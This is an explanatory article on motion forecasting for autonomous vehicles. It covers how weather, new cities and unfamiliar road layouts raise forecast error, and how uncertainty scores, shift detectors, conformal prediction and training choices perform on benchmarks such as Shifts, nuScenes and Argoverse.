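Even perfect measurements might not show what percentage of the loss comes from each cause. The table shows invented errors, in metres, for a forecaster in four situations.

| | Familiar layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar driving habits | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| New driving habits | 2.6 | 4.0 |

New layouts alone add 0.4 metres of error and new driving habits alone add 0.6, but together they add 2.0, so 1.0 metre arises only from the combination. This could happen, for example, at an unfamiliar five-way junction, where the lane shapes give the forecaster little guidance and it relies more on learned patterns of who goes first, which are wrong in the new city.

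*ControlledShifts* and the split by Ye and colleagues give estimates for the top row of the table, at least within one dataset. Tests on held-out cities correspond to the bottom-right cell. The bottom-left cell still has no estimate, so nobody can tell how much of a city's loss comes from driving habits alone and how much comes from the combination of habits and road layout.

nuPlan's recordings could help to fill that gap. A researcher could use graph descriptions like those in the Environments test to find junctions in Pittsburgh that closely resemble junctions in Boston, then match the scenes by speed and traffic density. A forecaster trained in Boston would face familiar layouts with different drivers. Any extra error compared with a Pittsburgh forecaster would come mainly from local behaviour, though that would still include responses to things the map leaves out, such as a badly worn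 road surface.

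## What do rain and snow do to motion forecasts?

Rain and snow can make motion forecasts worse in two ways. People drive differently, so a car that approaches a junction in the same way can take a different path in snow than in dry weather. The sensors also pick up less, so the forecasting model receives noisier or shorter tracks, and some are missing. Traffic engineers have measured the change in driving, and perception researchers have measured the loss in detection. But no one seems to have published a measurement of how much forecasting error rises in rain or snow within one city.

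### How people drive on wet and snowy roads

The US Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* reports that speeds on main roads with traffic lights fall by 10% to 25% on wet pavement and by 30% to 40% on snow or slush. On freeways, heavy rain lowers average speed by 3% to 16% and heavy snow by 5% to 40%. Many of these figures come from studies that are now over 20 years old. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent finding, from recordings of ordinary driving, that drivers were 23% to 29% more likely to slow down in rain.

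The ranges are wide partly because the studies come from different places. FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather*, a review of research up to 2006, includes a study of a rural freeway in Idaho, where drivers normally averaged 122 km/h but slowed by 9.5 km/h on wet pavement and 16.4 km/h on snow. Near Toronto, heavy snow lowered speeds by 37 to 42 km/h. The Toronto researchers expected the effect to depend on how used drivers are to snow and how well the road is ploughed. A forecasting model trained on snowy driving in one city may therefore be wrong about snowy driving in another.

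Most studies report following distance only indirectly, as road capacity. The number of vehicles per hour in a lane is 3,600 divided by the average headway, the time in seconds between one vehicle and the next. Rain in Honolulu lowered freeway capacity by 8.3%, which implies headways about 9% longer, for example 2.18 seconds instead of 2. Heavy snow near Toronto lowered capacity by 30%, which implies headways 43% longer.

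Compared with dry days, weekday capacity on six-lane German motorways was 13% lower on dry nights, 12% lower on wet days and 38% lower on wet nights. This difference between day and night is another reason to match scenes by time of day when comparing forecasts in rain and dry weather.

Snow also hides lane markings, and according to FHWA's review, drivers may then leave more room to the side. An HD map still contains the lanes under the snow. A forecaster that has learned to place cars near the lane centre could therefore predict the wrong sideways position.

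Some of these changes are visible in the forecaster's input. A slow car's past track shows its speed, so the forecaster can predict a shorter path. But the track does not show how early the driver will brake for an upcoming red light.

### From a longer braking distance to metres of error

Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and is 56 metres from the stop line at a red light. In dry weather its driver would brake at 3.5 m/s². The braking distance is

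v² / (2a) = 14² / (2 × 3.5) = 28 metres

so the driver would continue at the same speed for 2 seconds before braking. On snow, the driver brakes half as hard, needs all 56 metres and has to start now. These braking rates are invented, but halving them is realistic. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a study of safety margins for automated driving, puts the loss of tyre grip between dry and snow-covered asphalt at half or more.

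Up to this moment, the car's track is the same in both cases. The table shows how far it then travels, in metres, if the forecaster predicts dry-weather braking and the driver brakes for snow.

| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 14.0 | 28.0 | 40.3 | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Actual | 13.1 | 24.5 | 34.1 | 42.0 | 48.1 |
| Error | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

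After 5 seconds the forecast is 6.1 metres too far ahead, about three times the 2-metre miss threshold in Argoverse 2. After 8 seconds the error would be zero, because the car stops at the same line either way. A metric that uses only the last position can therefore fail to detect the problem if the forecast is long enough.

Slowing down beforehand reduces the error. If the driver has cut the car's speed by 30%, to 9.8 metres per second, stopping on snow takes only 27.4 metres. If a forecast uses this speed but assumes dry-weather braking, its error peaks at 3.4 metres after 2.8 seconds and falls to 0.3 metres after 5 seconds.

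In an emergency stop, the error is in the opposite direction. The shortest braking distance is v² / (2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. *VehDyn* (2026), a simulation benchmark for vehicle dynamics, sets μ at 0.85 for dry asphalt and 0.70 for wet. From 14 metres per second, the car stops in 11.8 metres on the dry road and 14.3 on the wet one. With half the dry friction, as on snow, it needs 23.5 metres. A forecast based on dry roads would place the stopped car 2.5 metres short of where it actually stops in the wet and 11.8 metres short on snow. This error is more dangerous for a planner because the car slides into space that the forecast showed as free.

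These figures assume a single forecast path. If the forecaster outputs several paths and one includes early, gentle braking, minFDE may barely rise. But the forecaster would probably still give that path too low a probability, because such braking was rare in its training data.

### How much detection suffers

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists three effects of bad weather on lidar: the signal weakens, raindrops or snowflakes produce false returns, and fewer points land on real objects.

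*RADE-Net* (2026) compares how well detectors find cars in different weather. The scores below are average precision out of 100, which is higher when a detector finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms.

| Detector | Sensors | Normal | Overcast | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel-RCNN | Lidar | 81.8 | 69.6 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 37.2 |
| MixedFusion | Camera and lidar | 84.5 | 76.6 | 55.3 | 49.6 | 44.9 |
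| DPFT | Camera and radar | 55.7 | 59.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| RTNH | Radar | 49.9 | 56.7 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 |

The lidar detector loses 42% of its score in rain and 55% in heavy snow. The radar detector loses 16% and 11%, though it starts from a much lower score.

Rain and snow probably do not explain the whole loss. The lidar detector also scores 12 points lower in dry, overcast weather, although clouds should not affect a sensor that supplies its own light. The recordings must differ in other ways, perhaps in location or in how far away the cars are.

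A weather label is also only a rough guide to how well the sensors work. *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar recordings, by how obscured the camera image was. The image was clear in 21 sequences and partly obscured in 28. In the other 9, snow, rain or fog covered the whole image and no objects were visible.

In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), detectors trained only in clear weather performed very poorly on real snow recordings from Canada, and adding some of those recordings to the training data improved them greatly. The location and the sensor changed along with the weather, so snow is only one possible cause of the poor performance.

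All these scores measure detection, but a forecaster needs tracks. If the detector misses a car for a few moments, the car's track has a gap. If it finds the car late, the track is short. For example, when two cars drive towards each other, each at 14 metres per second, a drop in detection range from 150 to 80 metres removes 2.5 seconds of history. Small position errors also affect forecasts. If two positions measured one second apart are wrong by 0.3 metres in opposite directions, the apparent speed is wrong by 0.6 metres per second, and extrapolating from the later position gives an error of 3.3 metres after 5 seconds. Trackers reduce such errors by averaging over many measurements.

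### Forecasts from real perception output

*Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs* (Xu, Chambon and colleagues, 2023) tests forecasters trained on nuScenes labels on tracks from real perception systems. Its main metric, mAPf, runs from 0 to 1. A forecast counts as correct only if the detected vehicle is within 2 metres of a real one and the closest forecast path ends within 4 metres of that vehicle's true final position. Missed vehicles and false detections lower the score. The other metrics cover only vehicles that the system detected. The table gives results for the forecaster LaPred, with distances in metres.

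| Source of the tracks | mAPf | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate (4 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.757 | 1.213 | 2.316 | 11.5% |
| Labelled positions, linked by a tracker | 0.730 | 1.353 | 2.513 | 12.5% |
| VoxelNext (lidar) | 0.317 | 1.669 | 2.914 | 16.6% |
| MUTR3D, larger version (cameras) | 0.198 | 1.892 | 3.043 | 15.0% |

With lidar tracks, minFDE rises by 26%, but mAPf falls by 58%. Judging from the published error counts, VoxelNext missed about half of the labelled vehicle positions and MUTR3D missed about two thirds. MUTR3D still has a lower forecasting miss rate than VoxelNext, probably because the vehicles it detects are nearer and easier to forecast.

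Xu and colleagues also added artificial errors to the labels, one kind at a time. Misplacing vehicles by up to 2 metres did the most harm, and swapping the identities of nearby vehicles did less. They left out vehicles that the system misses at the moment of the forecast, because it cannot forecast them. Further training on VoxelNext's tracks lowered minFDE from 2.914 to 2.631 metres but raised mAPf only from 0.317 to 0.339, since a forecaster can learn to allow for noisy positions but still cannot forecast a car that is missing from its input.

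Their tests of the map suggest what could happen when snow covers the lane markings and the vehicle has no stored map. Without any map, LaPred's mAPf fell from 0.760 to 0.239, or to 0.460 after retraining without maps. With a map built from the vehicle's sensor data, it scored 0.302, or 0.499 after retraining. If snow hid the lane markings from the mapping system, the score would probably fall toward the figures without a map.

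None of these results separates rain from dry weather, although nuScenes has weather labels. An earlier study, *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), did not compare weather conditions either. It tested three forecasters with artificial tracking noise, a real tracker and different traffic densities. It found that forecasts are sensitive to tracking quality, and suggested that models that don't use a tracker may be safer when tracks are noisy.

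### Direct tests and simulated weather

In 2023, *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* noted that researchers had paid little attention to how forecasting performance changes with conditions. For weather, this still seems true in 2026. No published study appears to give forecasting error by type of precipitation in a single city, whether on Shifts, nuScenes, nuPlan or the datasets recorded in winter. The data for such a test exist, since Shifts contains about 69,000 Moscow scenes with precipitation that its benchmark does not use.

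Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, come closest to directly testing the sensor effect. They added simulated bad weather to lidar data from real driving scenes, then used reinforcement learning to search for likely disturbances that make tracking or forecasting fail. This shows how weather can cause a failure, but it does not measure how much worse forecasts get on average in ordinary rain. The weather was also added after the drives were recorded, so the data do not include drivers' reactions to it.

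Fully simulated datasets have a similar limit. SHIFT, which is unrelated to the Shifts benchmark, comes from the driving simulator CARLA and includes rain and fog of varying strength. The weather, time of day and number of road users vary independently in SHIFT, which makes it easy to isolate the effect of weather on a camera or lidar system. Real recordings seldom allow this. But on real roads these factors change together. Studies in FHWA's review found 7% to 47% less traffic during snowstorms.

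According to Zhu and colleagues, CARLA does not automatically change road friction with the weather. If the simulated drivers do not change their behaviour either, cars move the same way in rain as in dry weather, and a forecaster that receives their exact tracks will have the same error in both. If it receives tracks from a perception system that runs on the simulated sensor data, any extra error in rain comes from the sensors alone. Such a test can therefore estimate how much rain worsens forecasts by degrading sensor data, as far as the simulated rain is realistic, but not how much it affects them by changing how people drive and how cars move.

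Zhu and colleagues' simulator, SceneFactory, calculates friction from the road surface and the depth of water. Its vehicles learn to drive by trial and error, and those that receive the water depth and surface type as input drive more safely on wet roads. However, its "hard rain" setting has a friction coefficient of about 0.001, compared with 0.70 for wet asphalt in *VehDyn*. At that value, a car travelling at 50 km/h would need about 10 km to stop. Even with realistic friction, vehicles that learn from a programmed reward might not slow down or keep their distance as people do.

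### Why cleaned tracks can hide the effect

Ettinger and colleagues refined Waymo's tracks so that forecasters could concentrate on how road users move and interact instead of on sensor noise. The refinement also removes much of the damage that rain does to the input. If the lidar loses a car for half a second in heavy spray, offline processing may fill the gap using later data, which a vehicle on the road does not yet have.

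Cleaned tracks still contain the change in driving, so a test on cleaned tracks from rainy scenes would mostly measure the effect of that change. Running the same scenes with the vehicle's original tracks would add the effect of the sensors.

The Shifts benchmark uses tracks from the vehicles' onboard perception system, so its input keeps some of the noise from bad weather. But Malinin and colleagues take the true paths from the same system, so bad weather can also distort the paths they score the forecasts against. This could make the effect of weather look larger than it is, although the benchmark also excludes faulty scenes and vehicles that the system lost track of, which could make the effect look smaller.

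Vehicles that the sensors never detect are the hardest to account for, because they are left out of the average error. Suppose a street has 60 moving vehicles nearby, with an average minFDE of 1.5 metres, and 40 far away, with an average of 3 metres. In dry weather the system detects all of them, and the overall average is 2.1 metres. If heavy snow hides the 40 distant vehicles and raises the average error for the nearby ones to 1.8 metres, the overall average falls to 1.8 metres. The metric improves by 14%, although forecasts for the nearby vehicles are worse on average and the distant vehicles have no forecasts.

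## Does a forecaster know when it is in unfamiliar conditions?

A forecaster can detect unfamiliar conditions only to a limited extent. An uncertainty score calculated alongside each forecast can identify many of the worst forecasts, and on the Shifts benchmark it does so nearly as well in new cities as in Moscow. But these scores hardly show whether a scene comes from a new city. The best method tested for that purpose gives a shifted case a higher uncertainty score than a Moscow case 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

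Malinin and colleagues consider good uncertainty estimates as important as accuracy, because nobody can collect enough data to cover every condition a car will meet. A bad forecast does less harm if it comes with a high uncertainty score, since the vehicle can slow down or ask a remote operator for help. In the earlier example, the forecaster gave only a 10% probability to the left turn that the oncoming car then made. If the self-driving vehicle had been warned that this forecast was unreliable, it could have approached the junction slowly enough to stop.

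### Unpredictable drivers and missing training data

Data uncertainty can remain even with more training data, for example about which way a car will turn when it waits at a T-junction without indicating. Knowledge uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, for example about five-way junctions when the training city has none.

One way to tell them apart is to compare the forecasts of the models in an ensemble. The table gives invented probabilities of a left turn.

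| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar T-junction | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar five-way junction | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The models' average prediction is 50% at both junctions. Their individual predictions agree at the T-junction, so a planner can rely on the average and prepare for both turns. At the five-way junction the average is of little use because the predictions differ.

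Disagreement between models can't reveal a pure concept shift, though. In the earlier example, where 10% of drivers turn left in the old city and 60% in the new one, five models trained in the old city would all wrongly forecast about 10% for the new city.

### Robust Imitative Planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement to choose a vehicle's own path. Their method, Robust Imitative Planning, works as follows:

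1. Train several models on recordings of expert driving, each on a different random sample of the data.
2. Generate candidate paths for the current scene by adjusting a path repeatedly to improve its score.
3. Let every model score every path by its log-likelihood, which is higher the more probable the model considers it that an expert would drive that path.
4. Combine each path's scores, using either their average or the lowest one.
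5. Choose the path with the highest combined score. The variance of its scores across the models is the uncertainty.

The scores in this example are invented.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −6 | −1 | −2.7 | −6 | 5.6 |
| B | −7 | −1 | −5 | −4.3 | −7 | 6.2 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −4 | −3.3 | −4 | 0.2 |

The average favours path A, even though Model 2 rates it very unlikely. The worst-case rule chooses path C, which no model ranks first but none rates very unlikely. The variance for path C is also low, so the vehicle would raise no alarm even though the models disagree strongly about paths A and B. That may be fine for a planner, which can take the path its models agree on, but a forecaster is predicting another driver, who may take path A or B.

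To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The models learned from an automatic driver in one simulated town, then were tested on roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles that the town lacked. With the worst-case rule, the vehicle completed 42% of the roundabout runs without an infraction, compared with 20% for a single model of the same type. At the unusual turns, the rates were 87% and 74%.

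The researchers also collected 50 crashes per method and looked at the uncertainty 4 seconds before each one. The variance across models was a useful warning sign, but a single model's likelihood was not. In another version, the vehicle requested a path from the automatic driver whenever the variance passed a threshold, and learned from it. Its success rate rose as it received more demonstrations.

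These results show that disagreement can warn of trouble on road shapes that never occur in training. But a new city has many ordinary streets, and it often differs from the training data in subtler ways than having a roundabout for the first time. Filos and colleagues also tested forecasts on real recordings from Boston and Singapore, but they could not control how the data were split, so that test doesn't show whether the method detects a shift.

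### Measuring whether uncertainty matches error

The Shifts challenge score was the area under an error-retention curve, which tracks the average error as true paths replace the forecasts, the most uncertain first. Suppose a forecaster makes these five forecasts:

| Forecast | Error (m) | Uncertainty score | Average error of all five after correcting it and those above it (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
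| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Before any correction, the average error is 2.0 metres. Each correction sets one error to zero but keeps all five forecasts in the average. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is

0.2 × (2.0/2 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.0/2) = 0.72

Correcting the forecasts in order of their true errors would give 0.64, and a random order would give 1.00 on average. These uncertainty scores therefore achieve 78% of the possible improvement over a random order.

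The area also depends on accuracy. A forecaster with errors half as large and random uncertainty scores would have an area of 0.50, which is better than the 0.64 this forecaster gets with a perfect order. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can be more sensitive to accuracy than to the quality of the uncertainty scores, so a comparison between forecasters also needs their average errors.

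### What the Shifts baselines detected

The Shifts baselines adapt Robust Imitative Planning. To measure uncertainty, Malinin and colleagues average the scores of the five chosen paths and reverse the sign, instead of using the variance across models. A forecast therefore counts as uncertain when even its best paths seem unlikely. This measure combines data uncertainty with knowledge uncertainty. If every model predicts the same very wide spread of possible positions for a car, every path gets a low score. For example, doubling the standard deviation in both directions at all 25 forecast positions lowers the highest possible log-likelihood by 25 × ln 4, or about 35.

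The table gives pooled results on the evaluation set. AUROC is the probability that a random shifted case has a higher uncertainty score than a random Moscow case, so random scores would give 50%.

| Model | Average cNLL | Retention area, cNLL | Average weightedADE (m) | Retention area, weightedADE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one model | 67.93 | 12.91 | 1.164 | 0.293 | 52.8% |
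| Behavioural cloning, five models | 65.20 | 10.57 | 1.082 | 0.258 | 52.1% |
| Deep imitative, one model | 55.60 | 14.32 | 1.618 | 0.458 | 51.8% |
| Deep imitative, five models | 56.73 | 15.16 | 1.490 | 0.411 | 50.9% |

For behavioural cloning, using five models instead of one lowers the retention area for cNLL by 18% but the average cNLL by only 4%, so most of that improvement must come from uncertainty scores that match the errors better. The deep imitative ensemble does worse than a single model on cNLL but better on weightedADE, so whether an ensemble helps depends partly on the metric.

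None of the four can usefully tell new conditions from old ones. The best variant using dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, reached 54.5%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty may be high everywhere, in which case a busy Moscow junction can look as uncertain as a scene in Tel Aviv.

The same scores still rank forecasts by error well in the new cities. For the behavioural-cloning ensemble, ranking by score gives a retention area 68% smaller than a random order does in Moscow, and 65% smaller in the shifted cases. The scores can therefore identify the worst forecasts in Ann Arbor or Tel Aviv without detecting that the city is new.

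### Detecting a new place and detecting a wrong forecast

In Wiederer and colleagues' forecaster, an encoder summarises each road user's situation in 128 numbers. To detect new conditions, they fitted a mixture of six normal distributions to the summaries from the Moscow training data. A summary that is improbable under this mixture gets a high score. To detect bad forecasts, they trained a small network to predict the forecaster's error from the same 128 numbers.

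| Score | AUROC for new conditions | Retention area, weightedADE |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of normal distributions | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Likelihood based on the forecast's own spread | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Predicted error | 52.3% | 0.232 |

A random order gives a retention area of 0.536, and a perfect order lowers it to 0.190. The predicted error achieves 88% of that improvement, although it barely distinguishes new conditions from old. The mixture is the best of the three at recognising new conditions but achieves only 28% of the improvement. The mixture's AUROC reached 59.3% in a variant of the forecaster with a fixed spread.

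Even perfect detection of new conditions would hardly help to find bad forecasts on this dataset. This forecaster's average weightedADE is only 20% higher in the shifted cases, which make up about a fifth of the total, than in Moscow. If a detector put every shifted case first but ordered the cases at random within each group, its retention area would be about 0.52, almost the same as for a random order. Errors vary much more within each group than between the two. For example, a car on a straight, empty road in Ann Arbor is easier to forecast than a car in Moscow that might turn either way.

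Malinin and colleagues found a similar division in their temperature-prediction task. Disagreement between models detected shifted data with an AUROC of 80%, compared with 66% for total variance, which also includes data uncertainty. But total variance was slightly better at identifying inaccurate predictions.

Detecting new conditions is still useful because an error predictor trained only on Moscow could itself fail elsewhere. Wiederer and colleagues recommend caution when a scene looks new but the predicted error is low. On average, their own predictor did not fail in this way, with a retention area 57% below that of a random order in Moscow and 56% below it in the shifted cases. These averages could hide rare failures, and they cover only two new cities.

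### Forecasting a past that is already known

A forecast can't be checked until the future arrives, so *Forecasting the Past* measures how well the forecaster would have forecast the past few seconds. An additional decoder, trained on Moscow data, forecasts the last 13 of a road user's 25 observed positions from the first 12 and the surroundings.

Because the vehicle has already observed those 13 positions, it can calculate the forecasting loss immediately. The warning score is the size of the loss's gradient at the decoder's last layer, which measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the values entering that layer. On Shifts, this score reaches an AUROC of 71.0%, while the loss itself reaches only 51.0%.

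A simplified example shows how the two can differ. For a single coordinate with forecast mean μ, standard deviation σ and true value x, leaving out a constant,

loss = ln σ + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

and the slope of the loss with respect to μ has size |x − μ| / σ². If σ is 1 metre and the forecast is wrong by 1 metre, the loss is 0.5 and the slope is 1. If σ is 0.25 metres and the forecast is wrong by 0.25 metres, the loss falls to −0.89 but the slope rises to 4. A small error can therefore produce a large gradient when the forecast is very precise.

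The score may therefore partly reflect differences in traffic, such as the share of slow or parked vehicles, whose positions are easy to forecast precisely. Comparing only vehicles at similar speeds would test this. The method has one advantage over disagreement between models because it uses the driver's recent behavior. If drivers in a new city react differently, their last few seconds of driving may already show it.

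Results on Argoverse 1 are less reassuring. After the researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast vehicles from the training data, the AUROC for detecting them was 70% to 79%, but the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the pattern on Shifts. Results also varied more between training runs. The researchers attribute this to unstable training after removing so much data. Because the difference in gradients can go in either direction, an operator would need labelled examples from the new conditions to know whether a high or a low score should trigger the alarm.

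The researchers also used the score to predict a planner's crashes in a simple traffic simulator. One second before a crash, it distinguished these runs from safe ones with an AUROC of 96% at intersections and roundabouts. One second of full braking on a dry road would slow a car from 50 to about 20 km/h, so a warning then would often reduce the damage rather than prevent the crash.

### What an AUROC of 71% means for an alarm

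An alarm needs a threshold, and AUROC does not determine how well any particular threshold works. If the scores of familiar and shifted cases both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 71% means that their averages are 0.78 standard deviations apart. A threshold that gives false alarms in 5% of familiar cases would then detect only 19% of shifted ones. Detecting 90% of shifted cases would mean false alarms in 69% of familiar ones.

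If 1% of 10,000 cases were shifted, the stricter threshold would produce 19 correct alarms and 495 false ones. If a vehicle slowed down for every alarm, 96% of its slowdowns would be unnecessary.

Averaging the scores of 20 road users would separate familiar from shifted conditions with an AUROC of 99% if the scores were independent. In practice they would be less independent, because neighbouring vehicles share the same road and traffic. More importantly, a vehicle does not need such a score to detect that it is in Tel Aviv, because it has a positioning system. The scores would be most useful for detecting single unfamiliar situations, which averaging over 20 road users could hide.

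The Shifts labels cannot show how well the gradient score would do that. They mark every case from a new city as shifted, even a car driving straight along an ordinary road. If only 40% of those cases were truly unfamiliar, a detector that recognised all of them and scored the rest like Moscow traffic would have an AUROC of just 70%. The gradient score could therefore be detecting all new-city cases weakly or only the unfamiliar ones well. It would be more informative to measure the share of large errors it detects at a fixed false-alarm rate, but *Forecasting the Past* tests the score on Shifts only by whether it separates new conditions from old ones.

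### Do 90% regions still work after a shift?

A planner may need a region that contains another car's future position with a known probability, rather than a ranking of forecasts. Conformal prediction calculates such regions from past errors, and *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies it to trajectory forecasts. Suppose an operator has 99 forecasts with known errors. For a 90% region, the operator sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, say 5 metres. A circle with a 5-metre radius around the next forecast position will contain the true position with at least 90% probability.

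The guarantee holds even for an inaccurate forecaster, because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. But this requires the new case to come from the same distribution as the 99 earlier ones, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains, and a new city can break that condition. On Shifts, the average final error of the single behavioural-cloning model grew by 40%. If forecast errors are normally distributed in both directions and grow by that much, a circle meant to contain 90% of the true positions would contain only 69%.

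*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found a loss of about that size in 6-second forecasts on nuScenes. Regions calibrated for 90% coverage on one group of vehicles and tested on another covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles. Correcting for the different mix of situations restored coverage to 90.5%. This result is for turning vehicles, not a new city. The correction also assumes a covariate shift, so it would not help where drivers respond differently to the same situation.

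A shift can also make the regions too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), regions calibrated on nuScenes vehicles slower than 5 metres per second covered 99.8% of faster ones, whose movements were easier to predict. The paper presents this as evidence that coverage holds when speed changes. But it tested only the shift from slow to fast vehicles, and regions calibrated on fast vehicles might well be too small for slow ones. Regions that are too large are also a problem, because a planner would avoid space that is almost certainly free.

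Another approach enlarges the regions in advance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that earlier regions for whole paths lose their guarantee after a shift, and proposes a robust version calibrated on data from the training environment. In a simple form, the operator assumes that the shift can change the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, and calibrates for 95% coverage to guarantee 90% after the shift. If the limit is 10 points, the operator must calibrate for 100%, which no finite sample of errors can guarantee without further assumptions. The operator also has to choose the limit before knowing how different the new city is.

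Local calibration avoids that guess. The paper on probabilistic zonotopes also tested pedestrian forecasts at five locations, each time with a model trained on the other four. Average coverage was 90.9% against a target of 90%, but the researchers had calibrated the regions on half of the test data from each new location. The result shows that local data can produce reliable regions without retraining the forecaster, not that its old regions remain valid. Similarly, *Uncertainty Quantification for Image-based Traffic Prediction across Cities* (2023) found coverage close to the target in Antwerp, Bangkok, Barcelona and Moscow. This is only indirect evidence about the paths of individual vehicles, because the study predicted traffic volumes and speeds for cells of a city map.

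Local calibration data are easy to collect for motion forecasting, since a vehicle can observe within seconds where the other road users went. A small sample is still risky, because with 99 independent cases the true coverage of a 90% region typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one sample to another, and an operator has only one sample. Cars in the same scene are not independent, so 99 cars at one junction provide less information than 99 cars spread across the city.

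## Which training methods reduce the loss in a new city?

Further training on recordings from the new city reduces forecasting error the most. In the Korean test, it lowered the average error of a forecaster trained on American data by 76%. Methods that use no local recordings reduce the error less or have weaker evidence. Describing each car's position relative to its lane nearly removes the loss on unfamiliar road shapes, but this requires a lane map of the new city. More training data from other cities also helps, though it lowers the error about as much in the old cities as in the new one.

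A lower error in a new city therefore does not always mean a smaller gap between the errors on familiar and new data. The table shows how four changes to training affect both errors. The AutoBot figures come from Feng and colleagues, the QCNet figures from Yao and colleagues, and the HiVT figures from Ye and colleagues. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data. Feng and colleagues report only the changes in error from fine-tuning, so the table applies those changes to the errors from their test with 30,000 examples per dataset.

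| Change | Forecaster and metric | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times as much Waymo data | AutoBot, brier-minFDE | 3.22 → 2.47 | 4.04 → 3.23 |
| Training on all road users, not one per scene | QCNet, minADE | 0.395 → 0.344 | 0.744 → 0.695 |
| Positions relative to the lane | HiVT, minFDE | 1.21 → 1.24 | 1.38 → 1.26 |
| Fine-tuning on the new dataset | AutoBot, brier-minFDE | 3.22 → 3.74 | 4.04 → 3.12 |

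For HiVT, the new data are unfamiliar road shapes from Argoverse 1. In the other rows, the forecaster moves from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

Extra data and extra road users lower the errors on familiar data and in the new city by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays almost the same. Lane-based positions and fine-tuning narrow the gap, partly by making the forecaster worse on familiar data. An operator expanding to a new city cares mainly about the error there, but the size of the gap indicates whether a method deals with what differs between the cities or just produces a better forecaster.

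### Training on several datasets together

Feng and colleagues also trained each forecaster on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo combined, about 2 million examples. Their framework covers 15 cities, but that count includes nuPlan, which they left out of the joint training. The table gives brier-minFDE on each dataset after joint training and, in brackets, the change from training on that dataset alone.

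| Forecaster | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.27 (−21%) | 1.99 (−4%) | 2.13 (0%) |
| Wayformer | 2.32 (−24%) | 2.12 (−11%) | 2.09 (0%) |
| AutoBot | 3.07 (−9%) | 2.54 (+1%) | 2.47 (0%) |

The gain from combining datasets depends on how much data the others add to the original one. The combined set has 63 times as many examples as nuScenes but only 12% more than Waymo. AutoBot gains the least, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the model's small size.

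Most of MTR's improvement on nuScenes comes from manoeuvres that are rare in that dataset. Its error falls by 42% for left turns and 27% for right turns, but by only 10% for cars going straight, and it rises slightly for stationary cars. One would expect this if joint training mainly corrects a covariate shift by supplying more examples of situations that are rare in nuScenes. In the cases that are hardest to extrapolate from past movement, the error falls only from 4.25 to 4.20 metres.

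These results do not show how a jointly trained forecaster would do in an unseen city, because all three test datasets are also in the training mix. Even a small number of local examples may help a great deal. MTR trained on Waymo alone has an error of 3.10 on nuScenes, compared with 2.27 after joint training, although nuScenes supplies only 1.6% of the combined data. Argoverse 2 may account for part of that difference, but MTR trained on Argoverse 2 alone has an error of 3.72. Training on Waymo and Argoverse 2 together and testing on nuScenes would separate the effect of adding Argoverse 2 from the effect of adding local data.

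Artificial scenes did not help. Feng and colleagues generated 30,000 of them in a simulator that uses rules to build roads and traffic. AutoBot's minADE on nuScenes was 8.36 metres when it was trained only on these scenes, 1.28 when it was trained only on nuScenes, and 1.30 when it was trained on both.

### Does geographic variety matter more than volume?

Feng and colleagues' results don't show that either variety or volume matters more in general. AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 was 4.48 after training on 30,000 examples from nuScenes and 4.04 after training on the same number from Waymo. Using 60 times as much Waymo data lowered it much further, to 3.23. When AutoBot was tested on Waymo, the source of the training data mattered more. Replacing nuScenes with Argoverse 2 lowered the error from 6.88 to 5.07, and using six times as much Argoverse 2 data lowered it only to 4.43.

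The variety that Feng and colleagues credit for Waymo's good results is not clearly geographic, since Waymo and Argoverse 2 both cover six US cities. Waymo has more turns and fewer easy cases, which an operator could also get by selecting scenes more carefully in one city.

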